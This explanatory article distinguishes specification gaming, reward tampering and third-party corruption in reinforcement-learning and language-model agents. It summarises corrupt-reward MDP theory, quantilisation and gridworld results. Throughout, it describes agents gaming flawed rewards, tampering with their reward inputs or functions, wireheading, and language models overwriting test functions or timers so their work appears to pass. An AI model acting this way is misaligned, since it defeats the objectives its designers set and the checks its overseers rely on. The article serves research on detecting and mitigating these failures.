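# Specification gaming, tampering and third-party corruption: telling apart three failures of AI agents

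## What are the three failures, and how do they differ?

Specification gaming, tampering and third-party corruption are three ways an AI agent that acts to earn a score can go wrong. In specification gaming, the designer has written a flawed objective, and the agent scores well on it without doing what the designer wanted. In tampering, the agent changes the process that produces its score. In third-party corruption, someone other than the agent or its designer falsifies what the agent observes or the feedback it learns from. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The same failures now occur in agents built on large language models.

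### One car, three failures

Suppose designers reward a self-driving car only for speed. It learns to jump red lights and overtake on blind bends, because stopping lowers its score. The speedometer and the program that counts the points both work correctly, and the car scores highly. The designers wanted passengers to arrive quickly and safely, but they rewarded only speed. This example is exaggerated, but milder versions of the mistake are common. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues ran eight simple sanity checks on reward functions from earlier research on self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws.

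Suppose the designers now reward the car for reaching its destination, as reported by the GPS receiver. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which the car discovers a bug in the receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination without going there, so it stops driving. This time the objective is reasonable, since the passenger wants to be at the destination. The problem is that the car itself has falsified the location data that determines its reward.

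After engineers patch the bug, someone broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals (spoofing). The receiver computes a false position, and the car drives carefully and legally to the wrong place. The car did not help falsify the signals, and every turn it took would have been right if the readings had been true.

An engineer with only the GPS logs would struggle to tell the last two cars apart, because both logs record an arrival at the right address when the car is somewhere else. But patching the receiver would not stop a forged signal, and neither that patch nor a defense against forged signals would change a reward for speed.

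### The parts of a decision problem

A few terms make the comparison precise. The *agent* is whatever makes the choices, here the driving software. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including the car's position and speed, what the lights show, and who is about to step off the kerb. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as braking or turning, and a *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each time step. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of its rewards.

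A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Everitt and colleagues also point out an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that the designer can assign rewards so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. Gaming and tampering are two different ways this assumption can fail.

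A real car can't observe the state directly. It has only camera images and a GPS reading, which together make up its *observation*. A partially observable MDP is a model that accounts for this limit. Because a single observation leaves out so much, a good policy may need the whole history. For example, if the camera recorded a cyclist passing behind a van, the car should still allow for the cyclist while the van blocks the view. The program that computes the reward also works from sensor readings and has no direct access to the street.

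Everitt and colleagues write this chain as two steps, which in slightly simplified form are:

*o* = O(*s*; θᴼ)

*r* = R(*o*; θᴿ)

Here *s* is the state, *o* is the observation and *r* is the observed reward, the score the agent receives. The sensor settings, θᴼ, are everything that determines how facts about the world become readings, such as the receiver's software and the camera's angle. The reward settings, θᴿ, include how many points an arrival earns. The true reward, *r**, is the score the designer intends the state to earn, and it depends only on *s*.

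With the speeding car, both steps work as designed, but the designers chose a θᴿ that gives a high *r* to states whose *r** is low. With the GPS bug, the car's own actions change θᴼ, so a car parked outside the depot produces the observation "at the destination" and earns the points for it. This is *input tampering*, in which the agent falsifies the information its reward depends on.

An agent might also alter θᴿ, which is *reward function tampering*. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to design its own update, replacing its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. Interfering with the human feedback that trains the reward function also counts as reward function tampering.

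In the spoofing case, an outsider interferes with the link between the state *s* and the observation *o*, so the policy picks an action suited to the wrong state.

The two equations use the same observation as input to both the policy and the reward function, a simplification that Everitt and colleagues adopt to keep the formalism small. In practice, the policy and the reward function may use different sources. Suppose the car navigates by GPS but is rewarded only when the passenger confirms the arrival. Spoofing the GPS then misdirects the car, and its reward drops, as it should. If GPS determines both the route and the reward, the same attack misdirects the car and also rewards it for going to the wrong place. A system that was still learning would treat the wrong trip as a success.

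### Where the break lies, and who caused it

These cases can be sorted by where the failure lies and, separately, by who caused it. The failure can lie in the objective, in the information used for scoring, or in the information used for acting. The designer, the agent or an outsider may have caused it, or nobody may have.

| What happens | Where the break lies | Who caused it | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
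| Designers reward speed alone and the car drives dangerously | Objective | Designer | Specification gaming |
| The car exploits a GPS bug and stops driving | Information used for scoring | Agent | Input tampering |
| The car rewrites the program that computes its reward | Objective | Agent | Reward function tampering |
| An outsider spoofs the GPS and the car drives to the wrong place | Information used for acting, and for scoring if GPS also sets the reward | Outsider | Third-party corruption |
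| An outsider submits fake passenger ratings, from which the car's reward rule learns | Objective | Outsider | Third-party corruption |
| The GPS receiver wears out and drifts | Information used for acting, scoring or both | Nobody | Sensor fault |

The two questions need separate answers. An engineer who finds a bad objective still has to ask whether the designer, the agent or an outsider caused it. The worn-out receiver is none of the three failures, though in the logs it could look like tampering or spoofing. Some models omit the cause by design. The corrupt-reward MDP (CRMDP), for instance, represents only the difference between true and observed reward, whatever caused it.

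Location can also be hard to determine. Readers commenting on Turner's essay about 2025-era reward hacking considered an AI that was told to make a function run as fast as possible and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. They discussed whether the timer was part of the reward function or an input to it. One reader doubted that the distinction was natural. Another counted the timer as an input, much like a camera, but accepted that edge cases exist. The second answer seems right if the timer only reports a measurement to another program that does the scoring, but it is less obvious if the reading itself is the score.

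### Accurate feedback and secure feedback

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) offers a compact way to separate gaming from tampering. It describes a simulation platform, also called REALab, that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built because ordinary simulators rule out tampering from the start. In a standard simulator, the agent's actions cannot affect the channel that delivers its reward. REALab stores the reward inside the simulated world, for example as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can pick up and carry off.

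Feedback, in their terms, is any information a designer provides to guide learning, such as rewards, demonstrations or advice. It is *accurate* if what the designer supplies represents the designer's true preferences, and *secure* if it reaches the agent unaltered. Standard reinforcement learning assumes both. Specification gaming exploits inaccurate feedback, while tampering makes feedback insecure. The speeding car received the signal its designers sent, but that signal didn't represent what they wanted. The designers of the car with the GPS bug chose the right signal, but the car corrupted it in transit.

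One system can have both faults. In another of the paper's hypothetical examples, an AI manages a national economy, and its reward combines the unemployment rate, inflation, GDP, a measure of inequality and other indicators. The AI might find ways to influence survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment stays the same, which would be tampering. Kumar and colleagues add in a footnote that the reward would be a poor one anyway, because even a long list of indicators is likely to leave out important things, which the AI would then sacrifice. Sacrificing them to raise the reward would be gaming. Fixing one fault would not fix the other, so the AI could still influence the surveys even if the list of indicators were perfect.

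The distinction between accurate and secure feedback only partly captures third-party corruption. An outsider who forges passenger ratings makes the feedback insecure, just as a tampering agent would, so insecure feedback alone does not show who is responsible. If an outsider spoofs the GPS of a car whose reward depends on the passenger's confirmation, the feedback can be both accurate and secure, but the car still ends up in the wrong town because the information it acts on is false.

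Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had already put outsiders in a separate group in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which presented a set of small test environments, each with a performance score hidden from the agent. They called a problem one of specification if the reward differed from the hidden score, and one of robustness if the two matched but the agent could still do badly. They classed reward gaming as a specification problem and adversaries as a robustness problem.

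Even in a simulator, it is hard to tell for certain who caused a break. REALab can measure how far the value the agent reads from a block differs from the value the feedback provider wrote there. But Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep the mechanism working. An agent with nothing to gain may knock a block aside while exploring at random, and some environments would disturb the blocks whatever the agent did. The researchers recommend looking at the amount of corruption together with performance on the real task, and comparing both with a baseline agent's results.

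### What people mean by "reward hacking"

The names of these failures are less settled than the distinctions between them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student copying someone else's homework to get the mark. Many later writers cite this definition. "Reward hacking" has several conflicting definitions.

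*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, divides reward hacking into two types, gaming and tampering. An agent games a misspecified reward function by exploiting it as written, as when a boat in a racing game circles to collect bonus items and never finishes the race. Tampering changes the reward function itself. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and an agent could in principle use it to redefine the score.

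*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms, but distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments that the designers failed to constrain. In the second category, the scoring may be sensible, but the agent finds a glitch that bypasses the challenge. The paper calls the boundary fuzzy. The car with the GPS bug would presumably fall in the second category, which makes it specification gaming in this paper's terms and tampering in the terms Everitt and his co-authors use.

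The broadest recent use of "reward hacking" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) applies the term to any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly without being the intended behaviour. The definition covers the racing boat, the cyberattacks that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026 on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an image classifier that detected pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients. The classifier learned from labelled examples and had no reward to hack in the ordinary sense.

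Other writers define the terms more by when the behaviour occurs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) mostly uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns while training on a faulty reward, and "specification gaming" for what it does once in use. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction because a model can cheat on a task that a user sets in words even if no training reward ever favoured cheating, for instance after training on documents that only discuss cheating. Better reward functions would not prevent this behaviour. The post proposes calling it "task gaming" and reserving "reward hacking" for exploiting a misspecified training reward.

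This distinction is different from the one between gaming and tampering, since the post's examples of task gaming include both. One model writes the expected answers directly into its code, which exploits the narrowness of the tests without changing them. Another tampers with the scoring itself by overwriting the test functions.

Two older terms are also used inconsistently. "Reward corruption", in the work that introduced the CRMDP, covers both gamed and tampered rewards. "Wireheading" alludes to experiments of the 1950s in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. It usually means direct interference with the reward mechanism, but some writers use it for tampering in general. Usage can shift even within a single paper. The introduction to Everitt and colleagues' study of tampering excludes gaming from the subject, but a later passage describes input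 tampering as a type of gaming.

The loose usage makes evidence harder to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a review, groups two studies of different behaviours under the heading "Reward hacking" and gives an overall verdict of a "consistent weak positive signal from both studies". One study examined specification gaming in reasoning models. In the other, models that had learned simple gaming went on to tamper with their reward. The tampering appeared in less than one per cent of cases outside the training environments, and only after an artificial curriculum that led up to it, so a reader who wants to know how often models tamper has to look at that study separately.

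## What can an agent do about corrupt rewards when it does not know the cause?

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) introduced the corrupt-reward MDP (CRMDP) and proved what an agent can and cannot achieve in it. The model leaves out the cause of an error, so an agent can apply any remedy that works in the model without first working out whether the objective is badly written, a sensor is broken or someone is forging the reward.

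### One function for every cause

A CRMDP is an ordinary MDP with one extra part. It has finitely many states, and each state *s* has a true reward *r*∗(*s*) between 0 and 1. The extra part is a corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes:

*r*(*s*) = C(*s*, *r*∗(*s*))

In a healthy state, C returns the true reward unchanged. In a corrupt state, it returns something else.

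The function C can describe very different failures. For a racing boat that games its score by circling in a lagoon, C raises the reward of the states on that loop and leaves rewards on the rest of the course unchanged. A household robot discovers that it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. C returns 1 there, whatever the true reward is. An agent that hijacks its own reward channel (wireheading) has reached a set of states where the observed reward differs greatly from the true reward.

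Nothing on the boat is broken, the robot has a faulty sensor, and the wireheading agent has tampered with its reward. In all three cases, C represents only that certain states give more reward than they should. Everitt and colleagues note that they could equally have defined the model with two reward functions, one true and one observed, and C as the difference between them.

They judge an agent by its *regret*, which depends on true reward and ignores observed reward. An agent's regret in a given world is the total true reward that the best possible policy would collect in *t* steps if it knew everything about that world, including which states were corrupt, minus the total true reward that the agent can expect to collect. The agent knows only that its world belongs to a certain class, so its worst-case regret is its highest regret in any world in that class. Dividing by *t* gives an average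 per step. An average near 0 means that the agent does almost as well as one with full knowledge, and an average near 1 means that it collects almost no reward when nearly the maximum was available.

### The mirror world

If the agent cannot rule out any combination of true reward function and corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results in optimisation.

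1. Pick any world, with true reward *r*∗ and corruption function C. Build its mirror by replacing each true reward *x* with 1 − *x*, so that the best states become the worst. Give the mirror a new corruption function that flips its input back before applying the old one: C′(*s*, *x*) = C(*s*, 1 − *x*).
2. In the mirror, the agent observes C(*s*, 1 − (1 − *r*∗(*s*))), which is C(*s*, *r*∗(*s*)), exactly what it observed before. The two flips cancel. The agent therefore sees the same histories in both worlds and acts the same way in both.
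3. At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. A policy that collects a total of *G* in the first world over *t* steps therefore collects *t* − *G* in the mirror.
4. Let *M* be the most that any policy could collect in the first world and *m* the least. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror is then *t* − *m*.
5. The policy's regret is *M* − *G* in the first world and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m* in the mirror. The two add up to *M* − *m* whatever the policy does, so at least one of them is half of *M* − *m* or more.
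6. Choose the first world so that *M* − *m* is as large as possible. That number is the largest regret any policy could suffer anywhere in the class, which completes the proof.

Suppose the household robot has 100 steps and can spend each one standing in the shower or baking cakes in the kitchen. Each activity gives an observed reward of 1 per step. In one possible world, the shower's reward is false and only baking is worth anything. In the other, the kitchen's reward is false and the designers want the robot in the shower. If the robot bakes for 70 steps, its regret is 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. The lowest regret it can guarantee across both worlds is 50, which is also what it would get on average by tossing a coin at each step.

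Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, since there is no connection between observed and true reward when every corruption function is allowed. The theorem implies that anyone who proposes a remedy must state an assumption about the corruption.

More experience would not help the robot either, because the shower gives the same false reading on every visit. Errors that come and go are much easier to handle. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) studied a learner whose reward at each step has a fixed probability ε, below one half, of being replaced by an adversary with any number. Most readings for each state and action are then genuine. Their algorithm is a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. It stores past readings, trims the extreme ones before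 averaging, and rejects any average outside a range that narrows as data accumulate.

After *T* samples, the error in its value estimates is on the order of 1/√*T*, the usual rate, plus a term of order √ε that more data cannot remove. Maity and Mitra also proved that no algorithm can avoid an error of order √ε, again using two decision problems that the learner cannot tell apart. The showering robot falls outside their model because 100 per cent of its readings in the shower are corrupted.

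### Two corrupt states are enough

Designers usually know something about where corruption can occur. Everitt and colleagues start with the modest assumption that some states are safe (a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors, say) and that at most *q* of the other, risky states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that observed reward is never far from true reward, but all of their examples violate that, including the shower, where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

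They then make the environment easy for the agent in three ways. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap. It can also stay in any state for any length of time. Finally, high rewards are common among the risky states. For any threshold δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of these states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half of them must have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

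Two idealised agents face this environment. One maximises observed reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The other assigns probabilities to all the worlds it might be in, treats each observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, and maximises the true reward it expects. If it concludes that the shower's reading is probably false, it has no reason to go to the shower. But Everitt and colleagues proved that both agents can have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of risky states, which is 0.99 with 100 risky states.

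In an example with ten states, the observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the agent can move to any state at will. After visiting them all, it settles on one, presumably the state that shows 1.0. But the true rewards of two states might be swapped, so that the state showing 1.0 is worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 is worth 1.0. Only two states are then corrupt, and high rewards are as plentiful as before. The agent sees the same ten numbers as it would if all of them were true, so it goes to the same state and stays there. It receives a true reward of 0.1 per step, while an agent that knew about the swap would receive 1.0.

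An agent that has learned to distrust perfect scores can still be misled. If it prefers the state that shows 0.9, the same construction works against 0.9. Each state's reading is the only evidence about that state, so the agent ends up favouring a particular value of the observed reward, and in some possible world the corruption sits exactly at that value. Everitt and colleagues' argument requires the agent's prior beliefs to produce a single favourite value, which nearly all priors do.

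The result concerns the worst case. By definition, the evidence-weighing agent does as well as possible on average over the worlds it considers likely, so if its beliefs about corruption are good, it may rarely be misled. But the examples that motivate the model are bad cases of this kind, in which the boat and the robot end up in corrupt states because those states look best.

### Checking one state from another

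In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a robot gets a corrupt reward in the shower, nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict that reward. *Decoupled feedback* removes the restriction to the current state. At each step, the agent receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may not be the one it is in, or a blank if no report is available from its current state.

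Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, here called a hall and a kitchen. Each has a true value of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. A corrupt state can distort any report the agent receives there. Suppose the ordinary agent observes 0 in the hall and 1 in the kitchen, while an agent with decoupled feedback receives reports on both rooms from each room, and the reports agree that the hall is worth 0 and the kitchen 1. The table lists the four possible combinations of true values and shows which rooms would have to be corrupt to produce each agent's evidence.

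| True reward (hall, kitchen) | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Neither | Neither |
| 0, 0 | Kitchen | Both |
| 1, 1 | Hall | Both |
| 1, 0 | Both | Both |

Since the two rooms cannot both be corrupt, the ordinary agent can rule out only the last row. It still has three candidates, and in one of them the kitchen is worthless. The agent with decoupled feedback can rule out every row but the first.

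The general theorem requires that, for each state, the agent can get a report from a safe state or reports from more than 2*q* different states, where *q* is again the largest possible number of corrupt states. A report from a safe state is correct by assumption. With more than 2*q* reports, at most *q* are wrong, so more than *q* are right and agree with each other. A majority vote therefore gives the true reward.

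The agent can learn every true reward by visiting enough states and collecting the reports. Everitt and colleagues prove that this takes a finite expected time, although their bound is very loose because it assumes that the agent moves at random. For a five-by-five grid with five possible actions, the bound is roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, while a systematic tour would take a few thousand. They also prove that the change in data alone is enough to bring the average regret of the evidence-weighing agent, which two corrupt states could defeat before, down to zero.

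Four ways of teaching an agent fare differently under the theorem:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning fails it. Each state has one observer, itself, so the conditions hold only if there is no corruption at all.
- In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the reward by watching a person act. The person's choice reveals something about the states that the available actions lead to, but usually only those a few steps away. There may be too few viewpoints for a majority.
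- An agent could learn human values from stories, including news reports, novels and fairy tales. A story can describe any state, and the agent can hear it in many places, so more than 2*q* viewpoints is a realistic number.
- A supervisor could occasionally give a careful evaluation of some situation. If the agent receives it back in the laboratory, a safe state, one report is enough.

Researchers had disagreed about whether an inverse-learning agent has a motive to corrupt its data. Some held that it has none, since it uses human behaviour only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues answer with a two-state counterexample. In the second state, the agent always perceives the human as trying to stay there. Either the human does want to stay, or the human wants to leave and the agent misperceives the action. The human's control over events is so unreliable that both explanations predict the same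 movements, and nothing the agent sees in the first state helps it decide between them. If the agent considers corruption unlikely, it stays in the second state for good, possibly against the human's wishes. Everitt and colleagues' example is far more contrived than the shower example, and they accept that inverse-learning agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

Stories can also be corrupted, for example if an agent finds a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness. The theorem allows for this as long as such places are few. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining sources, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

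Whether the theorem applies still depends partly on the cause of the corruption, because it assumes that errors vary with where the agent is, not with what the report is about. That assumption fits a faulty sensor, but not a supervisor who misjudges some situation in the same way every time or a designer who values only speed, because then every viewpoint gives the same wrong answer and voting can't correct it. If every state could be corrupt in a consistent way, the no-free-lunch theorem applies again. Later training methods such as decoupled approval build on the same separation between where an agent is and what the feedback is about.

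### Whether an agent uses the extra evidence

An ideal Bayesian agent draws the right conclusion from a reliable second report. Nik Khah's *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tests whether a language model does too, using a small game. Exactly one of two buttons earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds the reports flip, either because the point has moved to the other button or because the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result. The model sees the same history in both cases, as in the mirror-world proof.

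Nik Khah then added a verified record, one line giving the real result of a single round beside the result the scorekeeper had reported. The rules given to the model state that a scorekeeper who starts lying goes on lying, so one record is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is lying. Three large open-weight models from 2024, which had to answer with a single letter, caught a lying scorekeeper almost every time, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model always did. But when nothing had changed and the record confirmed the scorekeeper's report, the same model still called the scorekeeper a liar 38 per cent of the time. It understood the question, since it scored 100 per cent on the same histories when the prompt included the answer. Its accuracy on honest scorekeepers also fell by about 35 percentage points when the record covered round six instead of round five, a detail that was irrelevant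 to the answer.

Even a correct diagnosis often had no effect on what the models chose. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah also asked them which of two new buttons gave a reward. On histories where the two Qwen models had correctly identified a scorekeeper who reported the opposite of every result, they still took the scorekeeper's report at face value at least 80 per cent of the time.

These models are two years old and could not reason before answering, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The pattern still matters for anyone adding a verification step to an agent, because the cross-checking theorem assumes that passing a check restores trust as reliably as failing one removes it. An agent that acted on a false accusation would invert a working channel.

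### Looking for corruption in the rewards themselves

An agent with no second source can sometimes detect corruption from the observed rewards alone. If the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, a corrupt state with a much higher reward than its neighbours stands out as a spike. When the corruption in a CRMDP is "spiky" enough, the agent can identify the corrupt states, exclude them, and learn with any standard method. In two simple gridworlds, an algorithm that works this way detected the corrupt states and learned the optimal policy.

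An agent that made this assumption would detect the shower's corrupt reward if the rest of the bathroom gave little reward. It would miss a corrupt region whose rewards rose gradually towards the middle, and it would reject a real reward that was much higher than those around it. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the task. Tidiness probably changes gradually as a robot works through a room, whereas the reward for finding a lost key is zero until the robot finds it.

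*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes that the agent learn less from the observed (proxy) reward where that reward probably overstates the true one, so it does not have to classify any state as corrupt. The aim is to reduce the average gap between the two rewards across the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there. The agent still needs some way to estimate where the proxy is likely to be wrong, and the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a method that works for every kind of corruption.

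### Choosing at random among good states

An agent can use quantilisation without detecting corruption. A quantiliser chooses at random among options that score well, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor proposed the method while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for agents whose objective omits something their operators care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective does not penalise causing a crash.

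In the version that Everitt and colleagues adapted to CRMDPs, the agent first explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one of the states whose observed reward is at least δ, each with equal probability, goes there and stays. This version keeps the three assumptions about an easy environment and the limit of *q* corrupt states, and for simplicity every state counts as risky.

Let |*S*| be the total number of states and *k* the number on the list. In the worst case, all *q* corrupt states are on the list and worth nothing, and the others are worth exactly δ. The agent avoids the corrupt ones with probability 1 − *q*/*k*, so it can expect a true reward of at least δ(1 − *q*/*k*) per step. Because high rewards are plentiful, the list contains at least (1 − δ)|*S*| states. The guarantee is therefore

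δ × (1 − *q* / ((1 − δ)|*S*|)).

The threshold has two opposite effects here. A higher δ means that the healthy states on the list are worth more, but it also shortens the list, so the corrupt states make up a larger share of it. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(*q*/|*S*|), which makes both factors equal to 1 − √(*q*/|*S*|). Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the average regret is at most

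1 − (1 − √(*q*/|*S*|))².

If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the bound on regret is about 0.06. With 1,000 states, this is one corrupt state on a list of at least 32. Under the same assumptions, the two idealised agents can have a regret close to 1. But the bound rises quickly because of the square root, reaching 0.19 when 1 per cent of states are corrupt and 0.36 when 4 per cent are.

Choosing at random improves the guarantee because corruption tends to coincide with the states the agent would otherwise choose. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random. They compare it with shuffling the input to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is usually fast but slow on certain inputs. Shuffling removes the danger that someone has supplied one of those inputs.

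### Other ways of optimising less hard

Many learning algorithms already include some randomness, but not always a kind that protects against corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent with many actions, only one of which leads to a good state, with a reward just below 1. All the others lead to a corrupt state where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, but almost every random action also leads to the corrupt state. Both this agent and a softmax agent, which gives higher-scoring actions a higher probability, spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state. A quantiliser with a threshold of one half or less chooses randomly between the two states rather than among the actions, so it ends up in the good state half the time.

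Score-weighted selection can still help when the options do not all lead to the same trap. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots from camera images and verbal instructions. A verifier scores 75 candidates at each choice. Always taking the top one favours candidates whose scores are too high by mistake, so the researchers also tried drawing one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Under one type of error, called under-responsive dynamics, this raised the rate of safe task completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent and cut violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. Under random noise, safe completion rose by only 1.3 percentage points. When the odds were nearly equal, most of the verifier's benefit was lost, and no single setting was best for every type of error. The researchers call the method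 a modest mitigation.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about limiting the agent's capabilities instead of its choices. Its theorems concern an agent that maximises a proxy for the true reward. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe and would have done better with no information at all. But however little information is available, some proxy makes the agent useful if its capabilities are limited enough, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' law". Quantilisation leaves the agent's capabilities intact and limits how far it pursues its score, but this depends on good options outnumbering bad ones.

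That dependence is easier to see in another version of quantilisation that starts from human demonstrations. The agent ranks them by score and imitates one at random from, say, the top tenth. No behaviour can become more than ten times as common as it was among the demonstrators, which limits how much harm an omission in the score can do. *When to use quantilization* explains that this works when the score may omit some possible failures but does include the mistakes that demonstrators often make. If the score omits a harmful shortcut that people take every day, the agent would still imitate it, and might do so more often than the demonstrators did.

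Most agents also cannot collect reward by staying in one state, so Everitt and colleagues extend their quantiliser from states to policies. Their general agent picks among policies that draw reward from separate sets of states, and favours policies that draw on many states. Without this restriction, a hundred high-scoring policies might all get their reward from the same corrupt state. The guarantee becomes weak in practice because an agent that has to travel between rewards spends little time in any one rewarding state. Evaluating every policy would also take far too much data and computing time, and Everitt and colleagues offer the definition for theoretical purposes only.

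Kosoy's *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* gives a more tractable treatment of the same problem. It adds an unknown penalty to the reward of a finite MDP and shows that the best quantilising policy, like an ordinary optimal policy, need only consider the current state. It also presents a polynomial-time algorithm for computing this policy.

### The gridworld runs

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantiliser on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and every empty tile gave 0.1. The agent could move in four directions or stay put. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps and compared the quantiliser at three thresholds with Q-learning, which took a random action a tenth of the time, and with a softmax version of Q-learning. The table gives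 the average true reward per step. Its last column shows what a quantiliser would get if it were equally likely to settle on the corrupt tile and on each goal tile.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

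Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile in every version of the grid. Its observed reward was about 0.92, so anyone monitoring only that number would have thought it was doing very well. With four goal tiles, the quantiliser had almost the same observed reward as Q-learning but roughly 80 times the true reward.

The grid violates the assumption that high rewards are plentiful, which requires that at most half of the tiles be worth less than 0.5. Even with four goal tiles, 21 of the 25 are below that value. At the recommended threshold of 0.8, the theorem requires a list of at least five tiles. The four goal tiles and the corrupt tile make exactly five, and the quantiliser's 0.77 is above the 0.64 that the theorem would guarantee. With one goal tile, the list has only two tiles, and one of them is corrupt.

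A short list only partly explains the poor results with one goal tile. An even choice between two tiles should give an average reward of 0.45, but the quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.05, as if it had settled on the goal in about five runs out of 100. The threshold can't be responsible, because empty tiles give a reward of 0.1, so all three thresholds produce the same list. Everitt and colleagues do not explain the gap. Something in the implementation seems to have made the choice uneven, so the figures for one goal tile are weak evidence about quantilisation as they define it. The results for two and four goals are close to what an even choice would give.

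Individual runs also differ widely from the average. A quantiliser picks one tile and stays there, so a run earns either about 0.9 per step or almost nothing. With four goal tiles, about one run in five should end on the corrupt tile. A designer who deploys a thousand such robots can rely on the average, but someone who owns only one may have a robot that stays in the shower permanently.

The prospects look better for the racing boat. Circling the lagoon scored only about 20 per cent more than winning the race, so Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantiliser could give up about that much observed reward and choose at random from a wide range of winning policies. Wireheading probably yields far more observed reward than the intended task, but they speculate that a random choice would seldom lead to it, because it may require a rare and deliberate sequence of actions.

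### What the model assumes about the agent's world

In a CRMDP the agent always knows which state it is in, and only the reward can be false. But a self-driving car that receives forged satellite signals can be wrong about where it is. It may record the depot's reward as the destination's, or count two reports from the same place as reports from different places, which undermines a majority vote. Everitt and colleagues list hidden states and corrupted information about the state among their open questions.

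The guarantees also depend on the corruption function never changing, so that a given state always distorts the reward in the same way. An agent that builds a device to feed itself false inputs changes the corruption itself. Treating "channel hijacked" as a feature of the state, as the wireheading example does, partly represents this. But each new way of hijacking the channel then adds corrupt states, which raises *q*, on which the guarantees also depend. An outsider who watches the agent and moves the corruption to wherever the agent is heading violates the assumption more directly.

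Finally, the cross-checking agent and the simple quantiliser both rely on visiting every state, which is possible only because the number of states is finite. A car on real roads will never encounter the same situation twice, so it has to generalise from the states it has visited to those it has not. Everitt and colleagues leave open what conditions cross-checking would then require and how to define a good quantiliser.

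## What is specification gaming, and what reduces it?

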